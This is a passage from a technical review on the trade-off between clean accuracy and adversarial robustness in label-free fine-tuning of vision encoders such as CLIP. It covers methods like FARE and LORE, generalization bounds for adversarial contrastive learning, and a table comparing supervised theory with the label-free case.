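The claim that the training procedure causes part of the trade-off never depended on labels. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, test it for label-free fine-tuning. They minimise the same robust distance as FARE but limit the clean distortion of each image:

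‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖² ≤ ρ·‖φ_orig(x)‖².

A small second network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image. A larger ρ gives more robustness and less clean accuracy.

CLIP's ViT-B/32 had an average clean accuracy of 64.0% on 13 zero-shot datasets. Fine-tuning at 4/255 reduced this to 44.7% with FARE and 50.2% with LORE, so LORE's loss was more than a quarter smaller with the same architecture and training images. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was also higher with LORE, at 22.5% compared with 18.2% for FARE. The difference was larger for a small version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. After training at 8/255, its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 55.1% with FARE and 75.1% with LORE, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 30.0% with FARE and 36.8% with LORE.

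These results are good evidence that FARE loses some clean accuracy unnecessarily. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that its clean accuracy drops sharply early in training when the budget is large, and they suspect the model then settles in a poor local minimum. However, LORE can take several update steps on each batch of attacked images, and this extra training may explain part of its gain.

They also prove an upper bound on how much limiting distortion can reduce robustness. The bound includes the distance between the best encoder with the limit and the best one without it, which nobody knows for a real network. The bound does not show that the limit must reduce robustness at all. Khodabandeh and colleagues describe the trade-off in label-free fine-tuning as underexplored and call for deeper theory.

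### Images still matter when labels do not

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning needs more examples because the learner has to estimate the class mean precisely. In unsupervised fine-tuning, a pretrained encoder supplies an exact target for any image, so a shortage of images can still limit training even though no labels are needed.

Xing, Zhang and Cheng prove a lower bound on the squared error in the learned robust weights. With n labelled inputs, n₁ unlabelled ones and noise variance σ², the error is at least of order

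dσ²/n + dR²/(n + n₁),

where R limits the length of θ₀. With a frozen encoder as the target, σ = 0 and the first term vanishes. The second remains even though the learner has the original encoder. The best robust weights depend on how much each feature varies, and the learner can find this out only from images.

Training on too few images can also make an encoder lose features it has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a small budget selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. The proof holds wherever the targets come from, so it also covers a linear encoder. Suppose the encoder starts with weights θ₀ = (1, 1) and the only training image is (1, 0). Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget below the threshold then gives the weights (1, 0), so the encoder loses its second feature.

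This resembles FARE's large drop in accuracy on satellite images after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because FARE starts from the original weights and makes only two passes through the data, so training may stop long before it reaches such a solution.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never raises clean error in their linear model. Their proof still works if the new weights no longer have to fit the labelled data, although they do not state this version. The true weights are stable, meaning that no allowed perturbation changes their predictions, so moving the ordinary weights to the nearest stable ones can't take them further from the true weights.

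In the three-feature example, suppose the attacker can add or subtract multiples of (1, 1, −1), which never changes the true answer. The ordinary weights (0, 0, 1) have a clean error of 1. The nearest weights whose output is also unchanged by these perturbations are about (0.48, 0.05, 0.52), and their clean error is 0.52. Keeping the labelled example as well would reduce the error to 0.09. Making an encoder robust without labels can therefore improve its clean accuracy if the perturbations never change the correct output.

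Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness does not carry over in the same way, because its bound depends on label noise and an exact target has no noise. The network size needed to match φ_orig smoothly depends on φ_orig itself, and their theorem does not cover that dependence.

### Bounds for adversarial contrastive learning

The general Rademacher bound holds for any bounded loss, including the FARE loss if the embeddings have bounded norm. Showing that a small loss on new images implies good accuracy on downstream tasks requires a further argument.

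Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, provide one for a different label-free method. In contrastive learning, the encoder f sees an image x, a similar image x⁺ and an unrelated image x⁻. Training aims to make f(x) more similar to f(x⁺) than to f(x⁻). The adversarial version perturbs x to make this as hard as possible:

contrastive risk = E[ max over allowed x′ of ℓ( f(x′)ᵀ(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) ) ].

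Zou and Liu assume that every image comes from one of a set of latent classes, categories that exist but that the learner never sees. The images x and x⁺ are independent draws from the same class, while x⁻ comes from a class chosen separately. Let τ be the probability that this happens to be the class of x. For two-class tasks made from the same latent classes, they prove that

average robust risk on later tasks ≤ (contrastive risk − τ·ℓ(0) + complexity term) / (1 − τ).

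The main steps of the proof are short:

1. The loss ℓ is convex, so replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the average embeddings of their classes can't raise the risk.
2. The result is the robust risk of a linear classifier that uses the average embedding of each class as its weights.
3. With probability τ, the two classes are the same. The averages then cancel and the loss is ℓ(0), so this part can be subtracted.

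With ten equally common classes, τ = 0.1. The logistic loss in base 2 has ℓ(0) = 1, so if the contrastive risk is 0.4, the average downstream robust risk is at most (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.33 plus the complexity term. Every mistake has a logistic loss of at least 1, so the same bound applies to the average robust error.

For deep networks, the complexity term is even larger than in the supervised bounds. It grows with the square of the product of the layers' norms, because the loss multiplies two embeddings. Doubling the norm of every layer in a ten-layer network makes the term about a million times larger.

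Zou and Liu tested a penalty on these norms in a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. It raised robust accuracy by up to 1.6 points in three of four settings and by almost 10 points in the other, which is weak support for penalising the norms. Without the penalty, doubling the PGD budget from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 53.1%. The theorem limits clean risk, which is never higher than robust risk, but it does not show how that risk compares with what ordinary training would achieve, so it does not address this loss.

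### New classes, new images and pretrained encoders

Zou and Liu's theorem also leaves out three features of CLIP fine-tuning. The later tasks may involve classes absent from the training images, and their images may come from a different distribution. The encoder also starts from weights that already work well, whereas the theorem makes no distinction among the encoders it covers.

The choice of training images matters in practice. Xing and colleagues, who developed AdvFLYP, also tried its contrastive loss on ImageNet, with class texts in place of captions. Unlike training on web images and captions, this improved neither robustness nor clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they did not account for batches containing several images of one class, which training then pushes apart. In a batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has a 22% chance of sharing its class with another.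 The quantity τ measures this overlap, but the experiment does not separate the effect of overlap from that of the different images and texts.

Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce clean performance on new tasks more when it uses class labels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares supervised and label-free fine-tuning of a discrete image tokenizer, which turns an image into a sequence of symbols from a fixed list. Supervised training gave the best clean and robust accuracy on the ten-class task used for training, but clean performance fell severely when another model used the same tokenizer for different tasks. Label-free training preserved clean performance much better. Similarly, FARE, which is label-free, preserved clean accuracy on zero-shot datasets better than TeCoA, which is supervised.

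Other theory covers parts of the gap:

- *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) starts from a pretrained encoder. It bounds the adversarial loss on a later task by the clean loss plus a term that depends on the adversarial contrastive loss. The clean loss is an input to this bound, so the bound can't show how much clean accuracy robustness costs.
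- *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) studies inputs that combine a few hidden features. Adversarial pretraining, with or without labels, can produce hidden units that each respond to only one feature. A classifier trained later on clean data then inherits the robustness, provided that the new inputs combine hidden features in the same way.
- Kumano also proves that ordinary pretraining can't give optimal robustness on new tasks in the Gaussian-mixture model described earlier, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The tasks in this model have labels.

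None of these three results predicts the clean accuracy that an encoder such as CLIP will have on new datasets after label-free fine-tuning.

### Comparison of the results

| Supervised result | Premise about labels or targets | Status without labels | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error is clean error plus boundary error | Each prediction is right or wrong | Holds in changed form, as an inequality between distances | Triangle inequality; Nern and colleagues for the link to predictions |
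| No classifier is both accurate and robust on Tsipras and colleagues' distribution | The robust feature sometimes disagrees with the label | Holds in changed form, if the original encoder uses fragile features | Deduction, with a worked example |
| Nearby inputs with different labels force robust error | The labels in a pair differ | Holds in changed form, if their original embeddings differ | Deduction |
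| Separated classes allow a perfect classifier | Inputs with different labels are far apart | Holds in changed form, if inputs with different embeddings are far apart | Deduction |
| Linear regression has a trade-off under ℓ2 attacks and isotropic inputs | Targets are noisy | Holds in changed form, only for budgets above 0.80 | Xing, Zhang and Cheng |
| Features that vary little create a conflict | None | Holds above a budget set by the weights and variances | Xing, Zhang and Cheng; two-feature example |
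| Scarce data and a small budget lead to the smallest-norm fit | None | Holds for linear encoders | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Robust learning needs more examples | The learner estimates the target from labelled data | Holds in changed form, for images instead of labels | Xing, Zhang and Cheng, for linear models |
| Robust self-training does not raise clean error | Perturbations never change the true answer | Holds in the linear model | Deduction from Raghunathan and colleagues' proof |
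| Rademacher complexity limits the robust generalization gap | The loss is bounded | Holds for new images from the same distribution; unproved for new classes and datasets | General Rademacher bound; Zou and Liu for contrastive learning |
| Smooth fitting of noisy labels needs very large networks | Labels are noisy | Unproved | The existing theorem does not cover exact targets |
| A better training procedure recovers clean accuracy | None | Holds in experiments | Khodabandeh and colleagues |
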